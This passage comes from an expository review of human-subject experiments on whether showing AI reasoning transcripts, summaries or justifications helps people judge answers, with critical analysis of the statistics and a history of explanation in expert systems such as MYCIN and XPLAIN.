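overestimation = problems a person thinks they solved − problems they actually solved

Participants also rated their trust in the assistant, how interesting and exciting it was to use, and their workload. They rated workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which averages six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly people think they did.

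| Average for each group | Answer only | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and excitement (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

Fernandes and colleagues predicted that showing people either the full reasoning transcript or a summary would raise their scores. But people with the full transcript solved 0.72 fewer problems out of ten than people with only the answers, a gap of about half a standard deviation (p < .001). The summary made no detectable difference, and judging from the published averages and spreads, it is unlikely to have added more than about a quarter of a problem.

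Fernandes and colleagues say in their discussion that the full-transcript group performed at the assistant's level, but in their statistical test the group did somewhat better than the assistant (5.46 against 5.00). No group worked without an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three displays was better than no help.

The first two groups made almost exactly the same guess about their own performance. People with the full transcript overestimated themselves more almost entirely because they scored lower and did not notice, not because they had a higher opinion of their work.

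The other groups also judged their own work poorly. The researchers promised a bonus for guessing one's score exactly, but the guesses were almost unrelated to the scores in every group (correlations of 0.10 or less). After each problem, participants also rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. On average, they were only 5 to 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

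A standard way to grade such ratings is the Brier score, which treats confidence as a probability and gives lower scores to better forecasts:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Someone who is 80 per cent sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. A person who always answered "50 per cent" would score 0.25. All three groups did worse than that, averaging 0.289 with the answer only, 0.342 with the full transcript and 0.296 with the summary.

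Trust rose by about 0.2 points with either kind of reasoning. For the summary, this is the experiment's cleanest result, because the summary group and the answer-only group both used GPT-5. The summary made people trust and enjoy the assistant more without helping them solve more problems. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people seeking help also found a chatbot with no visible thinking less warm and less engaging, although the "thinking" a chatbot shows can be a statement of good intentions rather than reasoning.

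Fernandes and colleagues suspect that enjoyment leads people to overestimate themselves. When they entered trust and enjoyment into one statistical model, only enjoyment predicted overestimation. But they did not vary enjoyment experimentally, and people may have enjoyed the assistant more because they believed they had done well. Trust and enjoyment were also correlated (0.65), which makes their effects hard to separate.

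### Whether the full transcript overwhelmed people

Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44), which gives little support to the most natural explanation for the lower scores, that the full transcript was too much to take in. The groups were large enough to make this result informative. By a rough calculation, the true average rating for the full transcript was between 1.5 points lower and 4 points higher than for the answer alone, on the 100-point scale.

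Some components of the average moved in opposite directions. Frustration was 38.2 with the answer only, 29.7 with the full transcript and 28.8 with the summary. Mental demand was two or three points higher with either kind of reasoning than with the answer only. Time pressure was highest with the full transcript, at 31.4 against 26.5 with the answer only. These component scores call for some caution, because the summary group gave the highest rating for physical demand, 39.4 against 27.0, which is strange for a task of reading and typing.

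People rated the usefulness of the reasoning at 78.6 out of 100 with the full transcript and 75.1 with the summary, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, 19 of the 183 people shown the full transcript (10.4 per cent) described it as a burden. One called the replies "so incredibly long", and another asked the assistant to "dumb it down".

The comments suggest another explanation for the lower scores. In the full-transcript group, 35 per cent of people described using the assistant mainly as a source of answers, against 27.5 per cent in the summary group. Fewer described working out their own answer first and then comparing it with the assistant's (21 per cent against 29 per cent). Since the assistant was wrong on half the problems, relying on it would move a person's score toward 5. However, these are people's own accounts, and differences of this size could be due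 to chance.

People can also be overwhelmed by a transcript without reporting a heavy workload. Someone who gives up after three lines has done little work and may rate the workload as low. Workload ratings can rule out widespread complaints of strain, but they don't measure how much of the text people took in.

Even if the display did lower scores, length may not be the cause. OpenAI withholds GPT-5's raw transcripts, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-transcript group. Both models got five of the ten problems right, but participants could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and the smaller model may have answered these worse or less clearly.

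Another difference is the button, which Fernandes and colleagues argue should have helped because it let people form their own view before they saw the assistant's answer. That is plausible, but anyone who didn't press the button had to solve the problem without the answer that the other groups received automatically.

Participants took 43 minutes on average with the answer only, 51 with the full transcript and 59 with the summary. The summary group took longer than the transcript group despite having less to read. These times are inconclusive, though, because both groups that saw reasoning had to answer three extra questions after each problem, and everyone had to wait for the model to finish writing.

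### Ratings of four kinds of text

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, kept more of the material constant. They took raw DeepSeek-R1 transcripts for questions about who had worked where and when, like the one about Haigazian University. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then condensed each transcript into a summary of fewer than 100 words and, separately, wrote an explanation of the answer. GPT-4o-mini had the transcript when it wrote the explanation, so the explanation was not strictly after-the-fact.

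A program assembled the fourth kind of text from correct steps. For the Haigazian question, the text contained the relation between the two jobs, "during", and the supporting fact that the man had worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

Bhambri and colleagues recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five examples and rated statements about the reasoning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated the work involved from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Bhambri and colleagues give these results in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*:

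| Rating | Raw transcript | Summary | Explanation | Verified steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
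| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Readers rated the raw transcripts worst on every measure. They found them hard work and very frustrating, but not incomprehensible. The score of 3.46 for following each step lies between neutral and agreement.

The oddest ratings were those for gaps. People who read summaries were more likely to agree that nothing important was missing, even though a summary leaves out most of the transcript. They could not know what GPT-4o-mini had dropped, so a reader's impression that an explanation is complete is poor evidence that it is.

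The workload figures are probably some kind of average, although Bhambri and colleagues call them medians, because a median of 25 whole-number ratings must be a whole number. The published significance tests also fit these figures badly. For mental demand, the raw transcript did not differ significantly from the summary (p = .055) or from the explanation (p = .21), although the ratings are more than 1.7 points apart on a five-point scale. A gap that wide should be easy to detect with 25 people in each group. The tests did find significant differences in effort, frustration and all the interpretability measures, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single number.

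Bhambri and colleagues then trained four small language models on each kind of text. Three of the four answered most accurately after training on the raw transcripts, and the smallest Llama model gained the most. Although readers had rated the verified steps easiest to follow, those steps were among the least effective for training.

In this experiment, a transcript "helps a model" if it is good training material for a smaller one, which differs from helping DeepSeek-R1 reach its own answer. The questions were also all of one simple type. Still, the result is consistent with what happened when DeepSeek made R1's reasoning more readable and lost some performance.

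Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from the text the model uses. Such explanations would be easier to read, but they carry the same risk as transcript summaries. The participants only rated the texts, so it is unclear whether those who felt they understood the summaries could have answered questions about them.

### Reading closely and skimming

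The two experiments seem to conflict on effort. Fernandes and colleagues found that full transcripts and summaries produced almost the same workload, while Bhambri and colleagues found raw transcripts far more tiring. The most likely reason is that the participants had different tasks.

The LSAT group had a hard problem to solve, and their mental demand was above 70 out of 100 whether or not they saw any reasoning. Those who saw a transcript could skip most of it and still finish the task. Bhambri's participants had easy questions with the answers supplied, and they had to judge the text itself, so they had little choice but to read it.

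Two smaller studies of people who had to read closely support this interpretation. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors described long transcripts as repetitive and badly organized. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. In *Atlas* (2026), 14 people worked with long records of AI agents' actions. Thirteen reported a lower workload with a structured display than with the ordinary one (medians of 8.8 and 12.0 out of 20), though three found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary one.

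A physician who treats the reasoning panel as optional would therefore probably feel little extra burden from a long transcript. If the hospital required her to check the reasoning before signing an order, she would have to read it closely, which is tiring. A survey of physicians who only glanced at the panel would not measure that effort.

### Varying length alone

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have varied only the length of the transcript shown to human readers. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the effect changes as the text gets longer.

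The closest study is an older one, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). It showed people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the part that varied length, 179 people judged 40 answers each. Some answers came with a long explanation, others with a short one, and others with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

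People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone who guesses. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. In the terms Woods had borrowed from signal detection theory, longer explanations lowered people's criterion for accepting an answer without raising their sensitivity.

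The experiment did not isolate length, however, because the models wrote each version from scratch, so the content changed too. In one example, two carts collide and stick together, and the question is what they then have in common. GPT-3.5's short explanation for the answer "velocity" included the false statement that velocity is conserved in collisions. The long one gave the correct reason, that carts stuck together must move at the same velocity. Even the long explanations were much shorter than the raw transcripts that Bogdan and colleagues studied.

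*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes a better method, though it studies models, not people. Models tend to write more on problems they find hard and to get more of those problems wrong, so long transcripts can look harmful when difficulty is the real cause of the errors. In one small model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. When the study compared transcripts that followed the same plan and differed only in how many words they used to carry it out, the apparent harm almost disappeared.

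A study of readers would need the same control. Every version would have to come from the same model and contain the same question, answer, steps, mistakes and expressions of doubt. In J. Smith's transcript, for instance, "I see nothing about steroids in the notes" could become "I have looked in the notes for any mention of steroids, and I do not see one there". The longer version could not mention checking the medication list, because that would add a fact. The answer would also have to appear at the same moment for everyone, with the same buttons and wait.

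That design would show the effect of extra words, but real transcripts are long partly because they contain false starts and repeated checks. Removing these changes the content, so their effect needs a separate test in which some readers see the transcript as written and others see it without the rechecking. Fernandes and colleagues propose another test, comparing full transcripts with their summaries, which is closer to the choice companies face.

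In all these experiments, researchers should record which parts of the text people looked at. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a low workload rating came from someone who coped easily with a long transcript or someone who never read it.

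## Experiments on whether transcripts help readers judge answers

A physician could read every line of a transcript without difficulty and still accept a wrong recommendation. To find out whether transcripts help people judge answers, researchers have to count both the right answers people accept and the wrong ones they reject. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is relying on the AI when it is correct and on yourself when it is not.

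Measuring trust doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 50 of them are right. Someone who accepts everything judges 50 answers correctly, and so does someone who rejects everything. An explanation that persuaded the second person to behave like the first would raise trust as far as it can go and improve nothing. Readers benefit only if they improve at what Woods called sensitivity, or telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability is also known as discrimination, and a simple measure of it is:

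discrimination = percentage of right answers accepted − percentage of wrong answers accepted

It is zero for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything, about zero for someone who tosses a coin, and 100 for someone who makes no mistakes.

### Hard problems and five displays

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering institutes. Their participants had finished high school and knew the basics of these subjects. Palod and colleagues wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problems, because someone who can work out the answer doesn't need the explanation.

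Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random.

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only R1's answer. Another also saw R1's raw transcript, and a third saw a summary of the transcript by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups saw after-the-fact explanations by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which received the question and the answer but not the transcript. One of these groups saw a one-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer was correct, and the other saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why it might or might not be correct.

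One problem was to integrate x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. In its transcript, it uses a symmetry argument to remove the denominator, checks whether the argument is always valid, proves that it is, and integrates what remains.

The two-sided explanation for this problem uses the same solution to support the answer. The argument against the answer lists slips that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, which would lead to another of the multiple-choice options, but it does not attribute any of these slips to R1. An attentive reader might notice this and conclude that there was no real objection to the answer.

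| Display | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Raw transcript | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Transcript summary | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

### A hundred answers

These rates are easier to compare if we apply them to 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong:

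| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.2 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 53.1 |
| Raw transcript | 37.5 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 60.5 |
| Two-sided explanation | 33.9 | 23.4 | 26.6 | 60.4 |

People who saw only the answer did little better than guessing. The transcript and the two-sided explanation each added about seven correct judgements. People who saw the transcript accepted about seven more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and the same number of wrong answers. With the two-sided explanation, people accepted nearly four more right answers and nearly four fewer wrong ones.

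Palod and colleagues found that transcripts raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and did not raise acceptance of wrong ones, so transcripts improved discrimination as much as the two-sided explanation did. They nevertheless write that transcripts and one-sided explanations increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right from wrong. That description fits the one-sided explanation slightly better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it raised acceptance of right ones by 13.6.

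They also say that transcripts increased what they call false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust, the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong, was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. It was 47.3 per cent without an explanation, 41.9 per cent with the transcript, 40.9 per cent with the two-sided explanation, and below 44 per cent with the other two displays.

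The results support a more limited version of their warning. People who read the transcript still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, as they would have without it. For that reason, a physician worried mainly about dangerous recommendations might prefer the two-sided explanation, even though it led people to reject more good answers.

Which display is better also depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose it is right 90 times out of 100 and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before (they might not, if they knew how accurate it was). People with the transcript would reject 22.5 right answers and accept 5.4 wrong ones. With the two-sided explanation, they would reject 29.1 right answers and accept 4.7 wrong ones. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.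 That could easily be true of a question about which drug to give for meningitis, but probably not of most questions people ask a chatbot.

### What groups of 25 can show

These differences come from small groups. With 25 people, each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. (The published percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups fit 96 of each, or 24 people.)

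In their significance tests, Palod and colleagues compare every other display with the two-sided explanation. They never compare the transcript with the answer alone, which would test whether displaying a transcript helps. By a rough calculation, displaying the transcript raises acceptance of right answers by somewhere between 2 and 28 percentage points. Its effect on acceptance of wrong answers is somewhere between a fall of 14 points and a rise of 14. These ranges are too narrow, because the calculation treats all the judgements as independent, although each person made several.

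The experiment therefore gives some evidence that transcripts make people accept more right answers, but it can't rule out a similar effect on wrong ones. The summary by Palod and colleagues could still be correct.

Two of the 12 tests on how people judged answers reached the usual threshold for significance. People made more correct judgements with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = .032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided explanation (p = .017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests.

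The paper's separate estimates of the size of these effects are also less certain than the p-values suggest. The two-sided explanation improved correct judgements by an estimated 7.3 points over the answer alone, but the range, from −2.6 to +17.0, includes zero. The statistical models behind the p-values have margins of error about a quarter narrower than a simple comparison of the same number of judgements would give. This is odd because those models allow for differences between people, which normally widens the margins.

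Readers given the transcript and readers given the two-sided explanation did not differ significantly in how often they judged answers correctly (p = .93) or accepted wrong answers (p = .14). If the true difference in accepting wrong answers is 7 points, an experiment would need roughly 190 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

Palod and colleagues also asked people beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When people said they could not, they judged 46.7 per cent of answers correctly when shown the answer alone, 56.7 per cent with the two-sided explanation and 58.9 per cent with the transcript. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were right more often with the answer alone (80.0 per cent) than with the transcript (63.6 per cent). These figures are very unreliable because they divide already small groups further, though it makes sense that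 explanations would help most when people have nothing else to go on.

### Whether readers felt helped

After each judgement, everyone who had seen an explanation also answered whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The transcript did worst:

| Display | Judged helpful (%) |
|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 83.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4 |
| Transcript summary | 64.0 |
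| Raw transcript | 56.5 |

The odds that a reader called a transcript helpful were less than half those for a two-sided explanation (p < .001), the clearest statistical result in the study.

The result is also strange because the most popular explanations came from a model that had no access to R1's reasoning. People seem to have rated something other than accuracy, perhaps whether they now understood the problem. The ratings are therefore poor evidence about which display best reports how R1 worked, but they do show that transcripts often left readers without an explanation they could use.

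People accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found the transcript helpful and 35.6 per cent when they did not. Palod and colleagues take this to mean that convincing transcripts led people to trust the answers. But people rated the transcript after deciding whether to accept the answer, so the decision could also have influenced the rating. Someone who had just rejected an answer might be reluctant to call the reasoning behind it helpful.

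The published percentages suggest one way the transcript might improve judgement. They work out to 49 wrong answers among the 87 whose transcripts people found unhelpful, compared with 51 among the other 113. Confusing transcripts may be slightly more common when R1's answer is wrong, and readers may have noticed this.

With the two-sided explanation, acceptance depended much less on whether people felt helped. It was 59.7 per cent when they did and 50.9 per cent when they did not. An explanation that includes objections can help someone reject an answer.

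### When the reader knows something the assistant does not

The people in that experiment had less knowledge of the problems than the assistant. J. Smith's physician might know something important that the assistant wasn't given, such as a recent course of steroids that nobody entered in the notes. She would then need to overrule an answer that looks sensible without that fact.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) created this situation with 752 people playing hiring managers. Each job candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined whether hiring the candidate was correct, giving the most weight to personality fit (1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education). Participants learned the pattern from ten past decisions.

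For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit. Chen and colleagues never gave personality fit to the assistant, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they told participants this. For every candidate, participants made their own decision first, then saw the assistant's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for getting either decision right.

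One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a short piece of reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three reasons.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assistant, first 20 candidates (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreement with the assistant, next 20 candidates (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Gain in accuracy once people saw personality fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

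Everyone relied less on the assistant once they knew more than it did. But people who saw its reasoning overruled it in about four fewer decisions per hundred than people who didn't, and the extra information improved their accuracy less (p = .042 for the brief version of the reasoning and .002 for the extensive one). Giving three reasons had no more effect on agreement than giving one.

The difference in accuracy gains is a little hard to interpret. The gain is accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20, so people who start out more accurate show a smaller gain. Chen and colleagues say that showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy while people and the assistant had the same information, which would explain part of the difference. The agreement rates don't have this problem, and they support the main conclusion.

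People also read a rewritten version of Gemini's reasoning, because the raw transcript was too long for the experiment. Chen and colleagues had a model do the rewriting. For the extensive version, they told it to give three reasons that supported the decision, in the first person, as if it were working things out in the moment. For the brief version, they told it to state a clear decision and avoid phrases such as "difficult to decide".

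In effect, participants read a one-sided explanation that looked like a transcript. Chen and colleagues wanted to imitate the shortened reasoning that commercial assistants display, and the result may be a good reason to be wary of summaries that leave out a model's doubts. It is weaker evidence about raw transcripts, which often include those doubts.

Even a faithful transcript might not have helped much here. In one example, the assistant recommends against a candidate with little education and moderate experience because someone better educated with the same experience did not get the job. The argument contains no errors, but it ignores personality fit, and a reader can discover this only by asking what is missing.

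### Flawed reasoning behind a right answer

Readers might also lose confidence in an answer when its reasoning contains a mistake. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing the Reasoning* with 68 people and simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each person saw six answers with step-by-step reasoning. Half of the reasoning was correct and half contained a planted flaw. Some of it ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question."

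Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. It came with the answer, after a short delay, or only if the person pressed a button. The timing made no significant difference to trust, confidence or acceptance.

| Reasoning | Answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct | 94 |
| Flawed | 86 |
| With a statement of certainty | 96 |
| With neither statement | 91 |
| With a statement of doubt | 84 |

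Flaws in the reasoning changed people's acceptance by 8 points, but one sentence about the model's certainty changed it by 12 points, even though that sentence gave them no information about the question itself.

The experiment doesn't measure whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the published example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and still correctly concludes that the city isn't on the West Coast. Anyone who rejected that answer because of the bad step would have been wrong. If the other questions followed the same pattern, flawed reasoning made people worse at judging answers.

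Readers can reasonably reject an answer because its reasoning is bad, but models can recover from their errors, as Jia and Mu's model usually did on simple maths problems. A mistake in a transcript is therefore a reason to check the answer, but not proof that it is wrong.

Sun and colleagues say that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning would. But every group in their study saw reasoning, so the experiment can't support that comparison or show whether displaying reasoning is better than hiding it.

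### Confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, examined flaws and tone in moral judgements, a subject on which people have their own opinions. Each of 800 people saw one judgement, consisting of a picture, a short description of a situation, a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in a published set of moral scenarios.

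Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, Park and colleagues removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also varied the tone, using "might" and "perhaps" in a hesitant version and "definitely" and "clear" in a confident one. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

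People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5 per cent of the sound texts. This suggests that readers often fail to notice a missing justification, which was one of Clancey's main complaints about rule traces. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in a sample of explanations from six models. They acknowledge that some participants may have noticed a missing step and thought it too obvious to mention.

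The results also depended on the verdict:

| Reasoning | Error reported, verdict matches label (%) | Error reported, verdict contradicts label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 27 |
| Missing step | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 55 | 82 |
| Invented detail | 51 | 78 |

In the table, people reported more errors in both flawed and sound reasoning when the verdict differed from the label. The gap between flawed and sound texts stayed about the same: for contradictions, it was 51 points when the verdict matched the label and 55 when it didn't. People who disliked a verdict seem to have been readier to call the reasoning wrong, without being much better at finding real flaws. The table supports this simpler account better than Park and colleagues' suggestion that people examine reasoning less closely when they agree with the verdict.

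Tone had a smaller effect. People reported errors in 50.4 per cent of hesitant texts, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

That may be right, but these percentages must include the sound texts. People reported errors in the flawed texts about 58 per cent of the time on average, so the flawed texts alone would have given higher percentages. A confident tone could therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections, and the overall figures don't separate the two. Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that readers overlooked at least some real errors.

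### Why the results differ

In most of these experiments, showing the reasoning made people accept more answers. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted 57.3 per cent of answers overall when they saw the answer alone and 64.5 per cent when they also saw the transcript. Chen and colleagues found a smaller increase. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people relied more on a model's answers when given its explanation than when given only the source document. However, explanations did not increase overreliance in a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Those participants could also consult evidence.

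The extra acceptance helped in some experiments but not in others, most likely because participants differed in how well they could do without the reasoning. Palod's participants were close to guessing, so even a weak clue in the transcript could help them. Chen's participants had better information than the assistant, and moving toward its opinion tended to make them less accurate. The results for the law-school problems used by Fernandes and colleagues fit the same pattern. Participants outscored the assistant when they saw only its answers, but their scores were lower when they saw the full transcript.

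The texts also differed. R1's raw transcripts kept their hesitations and second attempts, whereas Chen and colleagues instructed a model to write supporting reasons. If doubt in a transcript helps readers recognize a shaky answer, a transcript with the doubt removed would remain persuasive without that warning sign. No experiment described here tested this by showing people the same reasoning with and without its doubts.

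The studies of tone also conflict. Sun and colleagues found that a statement of certainty raised trust and acceptance, while Park and colleagues found that confident wording changed neither trust nor agreement. Sun's participants saw certain, doubtful and neutral versions one after another, which made the contrast hard to miss, whereas each of Park's participants saw only one. People may also rely more on a model's confidence about facts they would have to look up than about moral questions on which they already have a view.

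All four main experiments recruited people online, and none gave them a patient to treat. J. Smith's physician would resemble Palod's participants in some ways and Chen's in others. If she rarely sees meningitis, she may be unable to check the assistant's list of likely organisms, and its reasoning could help her recognize a good list. But if J. Smith told her about steroids that the notes leave out, a fluent argument for covering only the common causes could make her less likely to act on that information.

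## Trials of justification as a remedy

J. Smith's physician can use what she knows about the steroids only if she understands why steroids matter in meningitis. MYCIN's rules left out this explanation, and researchers first tried to fix the problem by having a program justify its steps as well as list them. William Swartout built such a program at MIT around 1980 to advise on the heart drug digitalis.

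### A program that kept its reasons

Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but an effective dose is close to a toxic one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to the drug. An earlier M.I.T. program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, lowered the dose when it found warning signs such as high blood calcium. If a physician typed "why?" when the program asked for the calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. Like MYCIN's WHY, this reply showed which goals the question served but gave no medical reason for asking it.

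In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him any questions they had. One asked why the dose had been cut temporarily. Swartout could answer that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program couldn't give this explanation because its programmers had used that knowledge to write the code but had never stored it. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

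His solution was to have a computer write the advisory program and record how it did so. The system, XPLAIN, used a domain model, which held facts, mostly about what causes what in the body, and domain principles, which held general methods. One principle was a method for anticipating the toxic effects of any drug. Following it, XPLAIN looked for a finding that could cause the same dangerous change in the patient as a higher dose of the drug. It then wrote a step that reduced the dose only if the patient had that finding.

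For digitalis, XPLAIN found two matches in the domain model, low potassium and high calcium. Like digitalis, both raise the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. XPLAIN therefore wrote one step for potassium and another for calcium, and recorded the principle and facts behind each.

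When a physician asked why the new program wanted the potassium level, the answer came from that record. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, traces each part of the reply to its origin:

| Part of the reply, in shortened wording | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The program is anticipating digitalis toxicity | The goal above this step |
| Low potassium raises automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis also raises automaticity | The facts that matched the principle |
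| So if potassium is low, the program reduces the dose | The principle's method, with the finding and the drug filled in |

If the physician then asked about calcium, she got a shorter reply that left out what she had just read about fibrillation and described the analogy with potassium.

XPLAIN derived each justification from the same facts and principle as the step it justified, so the justifications were about as accurate as a rule trace. They also included the kind of knowledge Clancey called support. Storing an English sentence beside each step would have been simpler, but a programmer could then change the step and forget to update the sentence. Labels inside each principle separated the medical steps from the record-keeping, so that explanations for physicians could omit the record-keeping.

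The justifications left some numbers unexplained. In one run, the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20 because the patient's calcium level was 13, above the threshold of 11. The physician could learn why the dose was reduced, but not why the factor was 0.8. XPLAIN asked the developer to supply any numerical weights its causal knowledge needed.

Building the domain model exposed a mistake in the old program, which had treated myxedema, a disease of low thyroid function, as one more cause of sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout realized that myxedema did not meet the conditions of his principle, because its effect did not add to the effects of calcium and potassium in the required way. He returned to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, and a program should allow for this when it calculates excretion.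 The old program's trace accurately showed that it set a reduction factor of 0.67 for myxedema, but nobody could have found the error from that.

Swartout supports his claim of better explanations by inviting readers to compare the old texts with the new ones. The new texts are obviously better, but only an experiment could show how they affected users.

### What auditors found convincing

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports an experiment in which 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for diagnostic work in auditing. The system offered three kinds of explanation: a trace, a justification and an account of its strategy. Ye and Johnson measured how far the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about these conclusions. They found that explanations made the advice more acceptable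 and that justification changed attitudes most.

The result suggests that Clancey and Swartout were right about what experts find missing from a trace. The sample of twenty was small, but the participants were professionals looking at their own kind of work, unlike those in most later experiments.

However, a justification can persuade an auditor to accept incorrect advice, and a measure of belief change would still count that as a success.

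Ye and Johnson expect their findings to carry over to other fields where decisions are consequential, depend on judgement and are hard to verify. Choosing a treatment for meningitis before the culture results arrive is such a decision. A convincing justification of a wrong answer is especially dangerous there, because the physician may not discover the mistake until the patient gets worse.

The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* also found that justifications affected most of users' opinions of an expert system, including how easy they thought it was to use, even though the justifications had not changed how easy it was. Users apparently thought better of the whole system because it gave reasons. The dissertation adds that having to press even one key may affect whether people look at an explanation, so a justification behind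 a closed panel may go unread.

### An argument for either answer

A language model can supply the justification that MYCIN lacked whenever a user asks for one. But XPLAIN could justify a step only if its domain model contained facts that fitted the principle, and the case of myxedema shows how useful that restriction was. A language model has no such restriction, so if a user asks why myxedema makes patients sensitive to digitalis, it might correct the false premise or write a fluent paragraph supporting it.

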